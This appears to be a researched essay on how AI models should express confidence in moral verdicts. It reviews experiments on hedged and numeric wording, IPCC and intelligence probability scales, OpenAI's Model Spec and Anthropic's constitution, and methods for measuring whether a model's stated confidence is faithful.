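*Critical or Compliant* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that varied how confidently an AI spoke about moral questions. Each of the 800 participants saw a picture, a short description of a situation, and an AI's verdict that the behaviour was acceptable or unacceptable, with a step-by-step explanation. The researchers left some explanations intact and altered others by removing an important step, inserting a contradiction or adding an invented detail.

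The explanations also varied in tone. Hedged ones used words such as "might" and "perhaps", neutral ones used words such as "likely", and confident ones used phrases such as "definitely" and "without doubt". Participants said whether they saw an error in the reasoning, how much they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the AI with similar judgements.

| Tone | Reported an error | Agreement with the verdict (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
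|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4% | 3.70 | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 3.85 | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 3.78 | 2.70 |

The explanation's tone had no significant effect on agreement or trust, but people who read confident explanations reported fewer errors. This effect was clearest when the explanation left out an important step. A study that measured only agreement and trust would have missed it.

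The percentages in the table seem to include the intact explanations, in which 15.5% of participants reported an error that wasn't there. So hedged wording may have made people more likely to suspect an error in general, as well as better at finding real ones. The estimates of agreement are uncertain by about 0.2 points either way, so the study could have missed a small effect of tone on people's moral views.

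Park and colleagues found a strong correlation (0.82) between agreeing with the AI's verdict and trusting the AI. Participants who missed an error in a flawed explanation trusted the AI about as much as those who read an intact one. These results show that trust in an AI's moral judgement can mostly reflect whether it reached the conclusion a person already favoured, though the researchers don't claim that agreeing with a verdict makes people careless.

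The format may have only a limited effect on trust. A parent who already thinks snooping is wrong may trust an AI about equally whether it answers "definitely wrong", "probably wrong" or "70% likely wrong". The format might instead affect how carefully they read the explanation. Parents can find errors in the reasoning on moral questions too. If the AI first says that the child agreed to spot checks and later says that the parent read in secret, it has made a mistake, whatever the right verdict is.

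Other studies of moral advice have varied related features. In the experiments already described, Krügel and colleagues varied whether ChatGPT gave an argument, and Venerina and colleagues did the same with a supposed AI. One of Venerina and colleagues' participants had considered an act categorically wrong until the AI added that the situation was ambiguous, so an AI that explains its doubt can pass that doubt on to the user. *Anger Speaks Louder* (2024) kept an AI assistant's words the same in moral dilemmas and added animated speech balloons that expressed anger or sadness. Anger changed people's certainty about their own decisions significantly more than sadness did. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) examines how people choose between AI advisers that share their conclusions, their values or both.

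None of these experiments compared words with numbers, and no published experiment seems to have done so for an AI's moral verdict. The experiment by Park and colleagues comes closest, and adding a fourth group that read "70% likely unacceptable" would provide much of the missing comparison.

An experiment comparing confidence formats would need to include both accusations and acquittals, because people may resist a confident accusation more than a confident acquittal. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) tested this with an AI that judged whether people were lying and expressed one of five levels of confidence. When a less accurate AI was very confident that someone was lying, participants' ratings differed from the AI's by 39.5 points on average, compared with 22.6 points when it was very confident that someone was telling the truth. With a more accurate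 AI, the gaps were 26.4 and 15.1 points.

The gaps were much smaller when the AI was less confident. Some of that is unavoidable, because a person who stays near the middle of the scale will be further from an AI at either end. That doesn't explain the difference between accusations and acquittals, which might come from reluctance to call someone a liar. A parent could be at least as reluctant to accept an accusation against themselves. If so, "95% likely wrong" might persuade them less than "95% likely fine", and the difference wouldn't show in an average over both verdicts.

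### When nobody reveals the answer

In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, the differences between formats disappeared once participants learned whether the chatbot had been right. Trust was then 1.9 standard deviations higher among participants who had seen a correct answer than among those who had seen a wrong one. This gap was more than ten times the largest difference in trust between formats beforehand.

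People lost more trust in the chatbot when it gave a wrong answer with high confidence than with low confidence. Part of the extra loss may reflect a higher starting point, since people tended to think better of the chatbot when its confidence was high. One interviewee said they would be "very mad" about a confident mistake and would probably stop using AI. Stating confidence as a percentage did not lead to a significantly larger or smaller loss of trust than the other formats.

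All of this depends on someone revealing the answer. The parent may discover that the AI was wrong about a fact, for instance if it was sure the child would never find out, but not whether its moral verdict was wrong. The parent's first impression could then be the only one they form, whereas in the experiment it lasted only until the next page. The format would still make only a small difference to that impression, but no revealed answer would erase it.

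People need feedback to learn how reliable an AI's percentages are. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people each judged 50 times whether an AI had correctly identified the most common colour in a set of dots. The dots gave no useful information, so people had to rely on the AI's stated confidence, and they found out after each judgement whether they were right. A group shown an overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers at first, but only 19% in the last ten rounds. When high confidence instead meant that the AI was probably wrong, 44% of participants failed to adapt well.

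The researchers also estimated how people understood the percentages before they had any feedback. For someone with average starting values,

log odds of the accuracy they expect = 0.60 + 0.69 × log odds of the stated confidence

where the log odds of a probability *p* are the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). This gives the following figures.

| Confidence the AI states | Accuracy the person expects |
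|---|---|
| 30% | 50% |
| 50% | 65% |
| 70% | 77% |
| 85% | 86% |

People varied widely around these averages, and judging dots is very different from judging a parent. Still, the formula suggests that people combine an AI's stated percentage with some initial trust in the AI, which raises low figures most. If the same holds for moral verdicts, a parent who reads "70% likely wrong" could repeat the figure accurately and still treat the verdict as 77% likely to be right.

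In the dot experiment, Li and Steyvers found that most people corrected errors like this within 50 rounds. But a parent could ask a chatbot 50 moral questions and never receive the information needed to do the same. They might rely on their own opinions instead, and give the AI's 70% more weight because it has agreed with them before. Park and colleagues found a close link between agreement and trust, which makes this plausible. The parent would learn how often the AI shares their views, and could become more confident in its percentages without knowing any more about how often its verdicts are right.

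## Do ranges, confidence levels or words with numbers work better?

An AI can compromise between a word alone and a percentage alone. Climate scientists, intelligence agencies and doctors have all tried such compromises, including giving words official meanings, printing numbers next to them, stating a range or rating the evidence separately. Psychologists have tested several of these on thousands of readers. The tests mostly used forecasts about the climate, world affairs or medical treatments, and none used a moral verdict.

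### Words with official meanings

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, gives its authors a fixed vocabulary. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the current rules. American intelligence analysts follow Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), published as *Analytic Standards* (2015) by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the country's intelligence agencies.

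| IPCC term | Range | ICD 203 term | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 66–100% | Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Almost certain | 95–99% |

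A credence of 0.7 is "likely" on both the ICD 203 and IPCC scales, and ICD 203 also allows "probable" or "probably" for the same range. But a chance of 85% is "very likely" on the ICD 203 scale and only "likely" on the IPCC's. The IPCC's ranges also overlap, so "likely" includes chances high enough to be called "very likely". Wintle and colleagues point out that readers may assume "likely" stops at 90%.

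*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014), by Budescu, Por and colleagues, reports the largest test of the IPCC's scale, which covered 24 countries and 17 languages. Almost 11,000 people read eight sentences from IPCC reports and estimated the probabilities that the reports' authors had in mind, according to Budescu's *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (2016). One group could consult the official table, while the other saw the numbers in the sentence itself, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". In every sample, people's estimates were closer to 50% than the reports' authors intended.

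Reports differ on how much the brackets helped. Dhami and Mandel report that agreement with the official ranges rose from 28% to 54%. In Budescu's own summary, agreement for the four terms averages about 27% without brackets and 40% with them, and Wintle and colleagues give the same figures. None of the four terms reached 50% in Budescu's summary, so the 54% presumably comes from a different measure or another part of the data. Even by Dhami and Mandel's figures, nearly half of the interpretations didn't match the range printed in the same sentence.

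The researchers attribute the mismatch partly to people's existing beliefs, such as their political views. The mismatch could be larger for moral verdicts, since a parent may have stronger feelings about snooping than about rainfall.

The IPCC's definitions are also part of the problem, because many people use "very likely" for chances well below 90%. Ho, Budescu, Dhami and Mandel based new ranges on what Americans said they meant by the four terms, then tested them on British and Australian readers. About 40% of these readers' interpretations fell inside the new ranges, compared with 26% for the IPCC's. Redefining the words to match how people use them helped about as much as adding brackets did.

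An AI could adopt an official scale such as ICD 203, which gives "probably" a range of 55 to 80%, but that wouldn't help a parent who has never seen it. If parents read "probably wrong" as the Leeds students read "probably" in criticisms and impositions, only about four in ten would think of a figure in that range.

Writers neglect the scales too. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former American analyst recalls that only a tiny percentage of the thousands of assessments they wrote and edited used the ICD 203 scale. The analyst proposes four broader bands and describes asking ChatGPT to use them for the chance of a peace deal between Russia and Ukraine, to which it answered "Possible (30–50%)". So a chatbot can adopt a new scale when given one, but "possible" would have meant little here without the percentages.

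### Numbers in brackets

Wintle and colleagues compared ways of showing readers the official numbers. Their participants, about half of them Australian, read eight sentences from American intelligence reports, such as one saying that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" continue to deteriorate. They then gave the lowest, best and highest probability they thought the writers meant.

The researchers measured how far each person's range overlapped with the official one. If someone took "very unlikely" to mean 1 to 15%, for example, their range shares 10 points with the official range of 5 to 20%. The two ranges together cover 19 points, so the overlap is 10/19, or 53%.

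| Where the official numbers appeared | Average overlap | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 32% | 59% |
| In a table that readers could open | 39% | 64% |
| In a box that appeared when readers pointed at the word | 40% | 65% |
| In brackets after the word | 66% | 82% |

Only the brackets made a large difference. More than half of the people who could open the table never did, and those who did opened it for an average of two of the eight sentences. People seldom used the pop-up box either. Even among people who used these aids at least once, the average overlap was only 44% with the table and 49% with the box. An AI developer who explained "probably" on a help page could expect few parents to read the explanation.

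On average, people took "likely" to mean 73%, so an AI with a credence of 0.7 might use that word and be understood quite well by the average reader of a forecast. The numbers in brackets mainly help readers who take the word to mean something higher or lower than the average.

That left open whether the word had any effect once the numbers were there. Mandel and Irwin (2021) addressed this by adding a group that saw only numbers. They analysed answers from 1,202 people in Canada and the United States, who read about a group of 1,000 civilians caught in a humanitarian crisis. An analyst forecast that half of them would survive (or, in another version, die). Some participants read that this was "likely", some that it was "likely" with a range of 60 to 90%, and some only that there was a 60 to 90% chance. Others read the equivalents for "unlikely", which had a range of 10 to 40%. These ranges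 come from a NATO scale that participants had just seen, although some of those who read only words saw it without its numbers.

People who saw only words agreed least with the official ranges on all three of the researchers' measures. Their median estimate was about 50% for both "likely" and "unlikely", even though they had seen the scale moments earlier. Adding a word to the range did not measurably improve people's understanding of the probability.

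About 11% of the people who read only words gave 50% as their best estimate and as the lowest and highest probabilities the analyst could have had in mind, compared with 0.3% in each of the other groups. Mandel and Irwin suspect that some people can't translate a probability word into a number at all. Poor numeracy didn't explain these answers. If some parents have the same difficulty, they would learn from "probably wrong" which way the AI leans but not how strongly.

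The experiment may make words look weaker than they are. It asked about the chance that *half* of the civilians would survive, and people who had no other number might have taken 50% from the question. A parent asking whether something is wrong would not get a number from the question in this way. People who saw the range could still see it when they gave their estimates, so they could stay inside it without thinking about what it meant.

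Adding a word to a number can also cause problems. Dhami and Mandel describe a study of a cancer treatment's side effects, in which people who read a word such as "common" along with the numbers estimated the risk as higher than people who read only the numbers. In another study they describe, forecasters lost more credibility after a failed prediction if they had put the word before the number ("unlikely, 20%") rather than after it. By analogy, "probably wrong (70%)" could sound somewhat stronger than "70% likely wrong", especially to a parent who suspects that the AI chose "probably" to be tactful.

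A range in brackets is also ambiguous. In intelligence reports it defines the word, so an analyst would write "likely (55–80%)" whether their own figure was 60% or 75%. Mandel and Irwin warn that readers may instead take the range as the analyst's margin of doubt. Budescu recommends letting IPCC authors narrow the standard range when the data justify it, for instance to "Likely (65%–75%)", which would make the range specific to that finding. A parent who reads "probably wrong (60 to 80%)" can't tell whether the range defines "probably" or shows how unsure the AI is about this question. The AI could make this clear by saying, "I'd put it at about 70%, but anything from 60 to 80% seems defensible to me."

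Single figures in brackets avoid that ambiguity. According to Wintle and colleagues, a Canadian intelligence unit spent eight years adding figures such as "(1/10)" to its probability words. Its members resisted at first, partly because percentages might look scientifically calculated, but they got used to the numbers. Tenths are also about as precise as the superforecasters' accuracy justified. But in a moral verdict, "probably wrong (7/10)" might make the parent think of seven families out of ten.

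### Ranges on their own

A range can express the imprecise credences that some philosophers defend, and it can discourage the parent from acting on a difference of one or two points. But readers disagree about what a range means. Dhami and Mandel report that some people think the middle values are the most likely, some think all the values are equally likely, and a few think the values at the ends are the most likely. These differences persist even when researchers tell people that the midpoint is the best estimate.

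Other readers focus on one end of the range. Some believe the upper figure is correct, while others base their decision on the lower figure alone. The wider the range, the larger the parent's error. If the AI's best estimate is 70% and it says "60 to 80%", a parent who remembers only one end is off by 10 points, about half the typical error estimated earlier for "probably wrong". If the AI says "50 to 90%", the error is 20 points, and the range conveys the AI's best estimate no better than the phrase does.

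A parent might also choose the end of the range that suits them. Mandel and Irwin cite research in which people interpreted numerical ranges in line with their own worldviews. A parent who wants to read the messages could fix on 60% and one who hates the idea on 80%, and each could feel that the AI agreed with them. In another study they cite, people's interpretations varied less when the range came with a best estimate, which is a reason to prefer "about 70%, perhaps 60 to 80%" to the range alone.

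It also helps to state both ends of a range. Wintle and colleagues mention an experiment in which people's readings of "likely" were less drawn towards 50% when it was defined as "66–100%" than when it was defined as ">66%". If an AI says "at least 60% likely to be wrong", the parent may come away with a figure that is too low.

Ranges can make people wait. In a study that Dhami and Mandel describe, nearly half of the participants who saw a range waited for more information, although waiting was costly and the information was losing its value. The parent could often use the time well, for example by talking to the child. But if a stranger has arranged to meet the child that evening, a delay caused by the range could do serious harm.

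### How likely, and how well supported

None of these formats shows how good the AI's reasons are. The IPCC has a separate scale for this, which it calls confidence. *Consistent Treatment of Uncertainties in the IPCC*, from the Swiss Academy of Sciences (SCNAT), explains that confidence depends on the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence. IPCC authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement among scientists as low, medium or high. They combine the two into one of five levels of confidence, from very low to very high. Likelihood is the probability of a particular outcome, so scientists could have high confidence that the chance of something is about even.

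ICD 203 also distinguishes the likelihood of an event from an analyst's confidence in the basis for a judgement, which includes the logic, the quantity and quality of the sources and the analyst's understanding of the topic. To avoid confusion, ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

In medicine, many organisations use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) to rate the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies usually starts at low. Reviewers lower the rating if the studies have a high risk of bias, address a somewhat different question, or give inconsistent or imprecise results, or if negative results have probably gone unpublished. They can raise it for reasons such as a very large effect. The rating expresses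 how sure the reviewers are that the true effect is close to the estimate, not how likely a treatment is to help a particular patient.

GRADE also separates the certainty of the evidence from the strength of a recommendation. A panel can be very sure what a drug does and still recommend it only weakly because its benefits and harms are closely balanced. An AI answering the parent's question could be in the same position if it knew how the child would react but couldn't decide whether privacy outweighs safety.

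There is little evidence on whether readers distinguish likelihood from confidence, and much of it is complaints. A research paper from the US National Intelligence University, written in 2019 and released in 2024, reports that senior officials were confused by intelligence assessments that put the two in one sentence. In 2013, the official in charge of integrating intelligence told analysts to separate them in certain products, including the President's Daily Brief, and ICD 203 later made this a general rule. The confusion continued, partly because agencies disagree about what confidence measures. All emphasise the quality of sources, but some also count the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the risk of deception. The paper adds that most assessments seem to default to "moderate".

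The IPCC has had similar trouble. In *Confident, likely, or both* (2020), Janzwood notes criticism that authors applied the IPCC's rules inconsistently and that the differences between its scales remain unclear. Future Earth's *Medium confusion*, a commentary on an IPCC summary, complains that adding "high confidence" to a general statement seems to mean only "we think that". If experts struggle to tell the scales apart, a parent who reads "I lean towards wrong, with moderate confidence" will probably not realise that "moderate" describes the quality of the AI's reasons rather than the chance that it is right.

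Probability and confidence are hard to distinguish partly because the two scales aren't independent. In NIU's example of two imaginary countries, it is plausible to say with moderate confidence that Sylvania will "probably" invade Freedonia, but nonsensical to say with low confidence that it will "almost certainly" invade.

Probability theory can explain why. If an AI expects to learn from further reflection in a rational way, its present credence must equal the average of the credences it might end up with, weighted by how likely it is to reach each one. Suppose its credence that an act is wrong is *p*. Then

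chance that its credence ends up at 0.5 or lower ≤ 2 × (1 − *p*)

For *p* = 0.97, the AI can expect at most a 6% chance of changing its mind. For *p* = 0.7, the limit is 60%, so a confidence level can add a lot. One AI might expect to stay at 0.7 whatever it learns, while another might be equally likely to end up at 0.95 or 0.45, which also average 0.7. "Low confidence" would be a useful warning about the second AI if the parent understood it.

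There is no agreed way to rate confidence in a moral verdict. GRADE could rate research on how teenagers react to snooping, though much of it would start at "low" because researchers can hardly assign parents at random to spy on their children. But GRADE can't rate the claim that privacy outweighs safety. The IPCC's separate ratings of evidence and agreement might be easier to adapt to moral questions. An AI could say that philosophers have examined the arguments about privacy thoroughly but still disagree. A parent deciding whether to snoop would learn more from that than from "moderate confidence", which could equally describe a question that few people have thought about.

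### The parent's answer, rewritten

These findings suggest better wording for the AI's five possible answers. In a sixth, the AI names the consideration that its verdict depends on. In this example, the AI has the same doubts as in the earlier formula, with a credence of 0.5 that privacy outweighs safety and 0.4 that there is no danger for the messages to reveal.

| Format | The AI's answer |
|---|---|
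| Number | "I'm about 70% sure that this is wrong." |
| Range | "I'd put the chance that this is wrong somewhere between 60 and 80%." |
| Verbal probability | "This is probably wrong." |
| Hedge with a confidence level | "I lean towards wrong. My confidence in that judgement is only moderate, because people who have thought hard about it disagree." |
| Mixed format | "This is probably wrong. I'd say about 70%, give or take 10 points." |
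| Named consideration | "If your child isn't in any danger, reading the messages is wrong. If there is a danger, I'm evenly split on whether safety outweighs privacy. I don't know your situation, so overall I'm about 70% sure that it's wrong." |

The next table applies three of the four tests. The entries for misjudged confidence are based on experiments, though these mostly used forecasts. The other entries are inferred from the evidence, since nobody seems to have tested these answers on parents.

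| Format | Does the parent learn how confident the AI is? | Does the parent learn what the confidence is about and rests on? | What important information is missing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | Yes | Partly: "I'm sure" suggests a belief, but not its basis | The source of the doubt, and how settled the AI is |
| Range | Mostly, if the range is narrow | Partly: the parent may not know why there is a range | The source of the doubt, and a best estimate |
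| Verbal probability | Only roughly | No: it could be tact, or mean "wrong in most families" | The source of the doubt, and how settled the AI is |
| Hedge with a confidence level | No | Partly: it gives a reason, but "moderate" may sound like a likelihood | The AI's credence |
| Mixed format | Yes | Partly: "I'd say" shows that it's an estimate | The source of the doubt |
| Named consideration | Yes | Yes | How settled the AI is |

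All of the answers leave out how serious the wrong would be, so by a strict standard they all fail the test of lost information. An extra sentence could fix this in any of the formats.

The sixth answer has an advantage that better wording of the 70% can't provide. The AI's overall figure includes its doubt about whether the child is in danger, and the parent may know much more about that. Suppose one parent is 90% sure that there is no danger and another, who has found threatening notes, puts it at only 10%. If they keep the AI's view on values and substitute their own figures for the danger, the formula gives

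first parent: 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95

second parent: 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55

If the AI had told both parents only "70%", even a correct reading would have left one parent 25 points and the other 15 points away from what its moral views implied for their own family. These errors are about as large as the typical misreading of "probably wrong".

ODNI similarly asks intelligence analysts to state a likelihood and to explain how far a judgement depends on assumptions, what follows if those assumptions are wrong and what new information would change the judgement. The puzzle-game experiment indirectly supports this approach, because people caught more of the AI's mistakes when it described the piece it had chosen.

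It is not known whether any of the six answers would shift the parent's own view too far. Four of them contain numbers that could act as anchors. The sixth is also the longest, and its length alone could make parents trust it more, as longer explanations did in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues. The AI could shorten it by leaving out the last sentence, because a parent who knows whether the child is in danger doesn't need the overall 70% and would be better off without it as an anchor.

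This approach works less well if the AI's doubt is entirely about values, because the parent has no missing fact to supply. The AI can only say something like "I'm about 70% sure that your child's privacy matters more here than the danger." The parent still learns which question to think about, but the AI again has to choose between a number and a word.

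## What are AI models told to say, and does their stated confidence match their answers?

In its October 2025 Model Spec, a public rulebook for the models behind ChatGPT, OpenAI (2025) told the models to express uncertainty in conversational language and to avoid percentages and confidence intervals unless a user or developer explicitly asked for them. Under this rule, a model should not have answered "70% likely wrong" to a parent who asked only whether secret reading is wrong.

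OpenAI gives each rule a level of authority. The rule on uncertainty is a guideline, the weakest level, which context alone can override. A parent who asks "How sure are you, as a percentage?" should therefore get a number.

OpenAI also suggested wording for different situations. The last column adapts it to the parent's question.

| The model's situation | Suggested wording | A version for the parent |
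|---|---|---|
| It has no leading answer | "I don't know", "I'm not sure" | "I'm not sure whether that's wrong." |
| It has a leading answer that could well be mistaken | "I think", "I believe", "It might be" | "I think that's wrong." |
| The source of the doubt may matter | "If my sources are correct", "If I understand what you mean" | "If your child isn't in danger, that's wrong." |

The phrases in the middle row convey the AI's confidence poorly. A model could say "I think" with a credence of 0.55 or 0.85, and the intelligence professionals in Wark's survey agreed about as little on what "believe" means as on what "possibly" means. The wording in the last row is more useful because it resembles the answer that names the consideration the verdict depends on. In a related guideline, OpenAI told models to state their assumptions and suggest what further information would improve an answer.

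The rule against percentages applies only to the model's own confidence. If asked how many species of large animals died out in the last ice age, a model could answer "over 100" or "100–150", but "127" would break the rules. So a model could give the parent a rough figure for how many families monitor phones while describing its own doubts only in words.

### When a model should hedge

OpenAI told models to mention uncertainty whenever it would or should affect what the user does, and to be more explicit when a mistake could do serious harm. It also ranked outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer.

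Some invented scores show what this ranking implies for the meaning of a hedge. Give the five outcomes 2, 1, 0, −1 and −4 points, and let *p* be the chance that the model's answer is right. The expected scores are

confident answer: 2*p* − 4(1 − *p*) = 6*p* − 4

hedged answer: *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1

and zero for no answer. Hedging beats silence when *p* is above 0.5, and a confident answer beats hedging when *p* is above 0.75. A model that maximised its score would therefore say "I think it's wrong" at 70% and simply "it's wrong" at 80%. The parent would hear the same unqualified verdict from a model that was 76% sure and one that was 99% sure.

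The cut-off also depends on the stakes. If a confident wrong answer loses 9 points instead of 4, the model should keep hedging until *p* reaches about 0.89. A model with a credence of 0.85 could then hedge on a grave matter but not on a trivial one. The parent can't infer the AI's confidence from the hedge without knowing how serious the AI thought a mistake would be.

The ranking depends on answers being right or wrong, so it works for the facts in the parent's case. On OpenAI's list of causes of uncertainty, the contents of the messages would count as private information, and whether the child will find out would count as a prediction. Doubt about whether privacy outweighs safety has no obvious place on the list. The nearest entry covers questions with no definitive answer because of the nature of the world, and OpenAI's examples were subjective experiences, private information and historical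 counterfactuals.

### Opinions without a degree of confidence

OpenAI had a separate rule for opinions. A model asked for one was supposed to present its answer as "inherently subjective rather than expressing uncertainty", so it would say "this is only my view" instead of "I'm not certain".

The two phrases don't mean the same thing. A person can be sure of a preference and unsure of a fact, so calling a verdict subjective doesn't show whether the model's credence is 0.55 or 0.95. The subjective framing suits people who think moral doubt is about one's own values or culture, as most of Theisen's participants did. It suits the parent less if the AI could be mistaken about whether the act is wrong, because it leaves out how likely the AI thinks it is to be mistaken.

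A model that followed OpenAI's 2025 default would often give no verdict on moral questions. OpenAI told models to generally describe relevant laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance, for example on the legality of euthanasia. But models were to state clearly that fundamental human rights violations, such as slavery, are wrong. They were also to answer plainly when a question had no moral ambiguity, for example by saying "yes" when asked whether tall people should be allowed to play sports.

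In one of OpenAI's examples, the model may tell a user that it's perfectly okay to enjoy reading erotica with their wife. In another, a user wonders whether a relationship is over, and the model should help them think without deciding for them. A parent secretly reading a teenager's messages falls somewhere between these cases. Parents and teenagers disagree about reading messages, so the default would probably favour a balanced answer. The rules could plausibly support any of these approaches, depending on the version of the parent's question.

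| The parent asks | An answer consistent with the 2025 rules |
|---|---|
| "Is it wrong to read them?" | Considerations on both sides, without a verdict |
| "What's your own opinion?" | No opinion, or a view presented as subjective |
| "How likely is it to be wrong, as a percentage?" | A rounded figure, presented as a subjective estimate |
| "You have to pick a side." | A verdict, with a reminder that it may not reflect OpenAI's view |

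A balanced answer gives no verdict, so it can't make the parent overestimate the AI's confidence in one. It could still influence them through which considerations it includes and how it orders them. OpenAI forbade models to steer users by omitting viewpoints or emphasising them selectively, because it regards forming opinions as a core part of human autonomy. It acknowledged that staying neutral on some moral topics may be controversial.

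A forced verdict can mean very little. In the example for the last row, a user insists that the model choose a side, and the model replies that it is flipping an imaginary coin, which lands on "yes". A percentage given only because the parent demanded one might have as little basis, though it would look more considered.

OpenAI's rule on honesty, by contrast, told models to be forthright about their confidence and not to withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding. Yet in one of OpenAI's examples, a model asked about affirmative action may reply that it has no opinions on the subject. If that model gave the same verdict on the policy every time it was forced to choose, the denial would be hard to reconcile with its behaviour. OpenAI also accepted a reply that avoids this problem by calling the topic complex and describing both positions.

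OpenAI's honesty rule didn't allow even white lies told out of kindness. When a user who has cheated on a girlfriend asks whether she will forgive them, the model may not comfort them by saying it is sure she will. By the same standard, a model that is confident secret reading is wrong shouldn't say "possibly wrong" to spare the parent's feelings. Parents who expect the tact of a family doctor could therefore take "possibly wrong" as a polite way of saying "wrong" and overestimate the confidence of a model that follows the rule.

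But the confidence a model states might not come from its own assessment. OpenAI let developers who build products on its models replace the neutral stance with a particular point of view, and noted that users may not know. For example, a parenting app could instruct the model to answer as a firm defender of children's privacy. If the model then said that reading a child's messages was "definitely wrong", it would be expressing the developer's position, and if it said "95% likely wrong", nobody would have estimated that number.

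### Later rules, and another developer's approach

OpenAI has since revised these rules several times. Its *Model Release Notes* describe an August 2026 update that removed outdated guidance for models without step-by-step reasoning and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits. A larger rewrite on 29 October 2026 centred the guidance on five values, including honesty and human agency, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that honesty includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about, and that human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand and choose for themselves.

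Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reported that the rewrite dropped most of the old rules on style. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, adds that style should now depend more on users' preferences. The 2025 rule on percentages may no longer apply, since a rule about conversational wording could easily count as style. If style does follow preferences, a parent who likes percentages might get them without asking each time.

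Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions of the spec and found them similar in philosophy and practice. Under a new passage that Mowshowitz quotes, the model should consider how users might respond to overlooked consequences or a chance to think more carefully, but should not treat its prediction of their eventual decision as a decision they have made. In the parent's case, the figure "70% likely wrong" would undermine this rule if the parent took it as a prediction of their own eventual view.

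In its January 2026 constitution, Anthropic instead asks its Claude models for calibrated uncertainty across ethical positions and metaethical ones, such as views about whether there are moral facts at all. A model that followed this could tell the parent that it leans towards "wrong" and roughly how strongly, whereas under OpenAI's 2025 default it would only describe the considerations. Mowshowitz sees a broader contrast between OpenAI's rules of action and Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue, and thinks the October rewrite widened it.

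A model told to be calibrated doesn't have to give percentages, since "almost certainly wrong" can overstate its confidence just as "95%" can. But without a record of correct moral verdicts, nobody can check whether the model has followed the instruction.

Published rules also do not guarantee that models will follow them. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that its production models did not yet fully reflect the Spec, and Cornelißen found the same caveat in the 2026 version. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models against their developers' published rules. OpenAI's gpt-4.1 scored an average of 79%, and Anthropic's claude-3-7-sonnet scored 84% on an earlier constitution. OpenAI's models did better on rules about presenting varied political opinions than on some others, such as those about regulated advice.

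These averages cover many rules, so a model could score 79% and still regularly break the one about percentages. The models are also old, and OpenAI removed gpt-4.1 from ChatGPT in February 2026. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents newer tests that OpenAI uses to measure how well models follow the Spec. Even if a model followed a rule about wording perfectly, the confidence it stated might not correspond to anything in the model.

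### Getting a confidence out of a model

A language model produces text one piece at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next piece, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. The model can therefore give different answers to the same question, and researchers can compare how often it gives each answer with the confidence it states.

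| Method | What the researcher does | Main weakness on moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| Asking | Asks the model for a number | The model may produce a plausible figure unrelated to how it reaches its verdict |
| Reading the wording | Has a person or another model turn phrases such as "I think" into numbers | Readers disagree about the phrases |
| Repeated sampling | Asks the same question many times and counts the verdicts | Stable verdicts can go with real doubt |
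| Internal probabilities | Compares the probabilities of "wrong" and "acceptable" as the next word | The result can change if the model reasons before answering |

If a model must answer with a single word and the software samples that word in proportion to the model's internal probabilities, the share of runs that produce the word "wrong" will approach that word's probability as the number of runs grows. If the model writes out its reasons first, those reasons can differ between runs, and the probability of the final word depends on the reasons written in that run.

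Petridis and colleagues note that models' own beliefs affect how they read probability words much more than people's do, which is a problem when a researcher uses another model to judge the wording. A judge that disapproves of snooping might read "probably wrong" as 85%, while one that approves of it might read the same words as 65%. The researcher would then mistake part of the judge's opinion for the tested model's confidence.

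In the study by Steyvers and colleagues, the models' internal probabilities were a useful guide to their mistakes on factual questions, but in the puzzle game the AI's own uncertainty was a poor guide. Stated confidence can be unreliable because the model's internal uncertainty doesn't match its mistakes well, or because its wording doesn't convey that uncertainty.

### Faithful is not the same as correct

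Calibration is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, while faithfulness is how well that confidence matches the model's own behaviour. A model that names Sydney as the capital of Australia in all 20 runs, and says it is 99% sure each time, is faithful but mistaken. When a moral question has no answer key, researchers can measure only faithfulness.

A simple score takes the confidence *s* that the model states in its answer and the share *c* of runs that give the same answer:

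faithfulness = 1 − average of |*s* − *c*|

Suppose a model answers "wrong" in 14 of 20 runs. Its score on those answers is perfect if it gives its confidence as 70% each time, and 0.75 if it gives 95%.

A model can have a high average score without ever adjusting its confidence. Suppose it gives the same answer every time on 90 of 100 questions and splits evenly on the other ten, but always states 95% confidence. The gap is 5 points on the stable questions and 45 on the others, which averages 9 points, so the model scores 0.91. Scoring the two groups separately and weighting them equally lowers the result to 0.75. The second score better reflects a parent's questions, which are more likely to be about a dilemma than about something the model always answers the same way.

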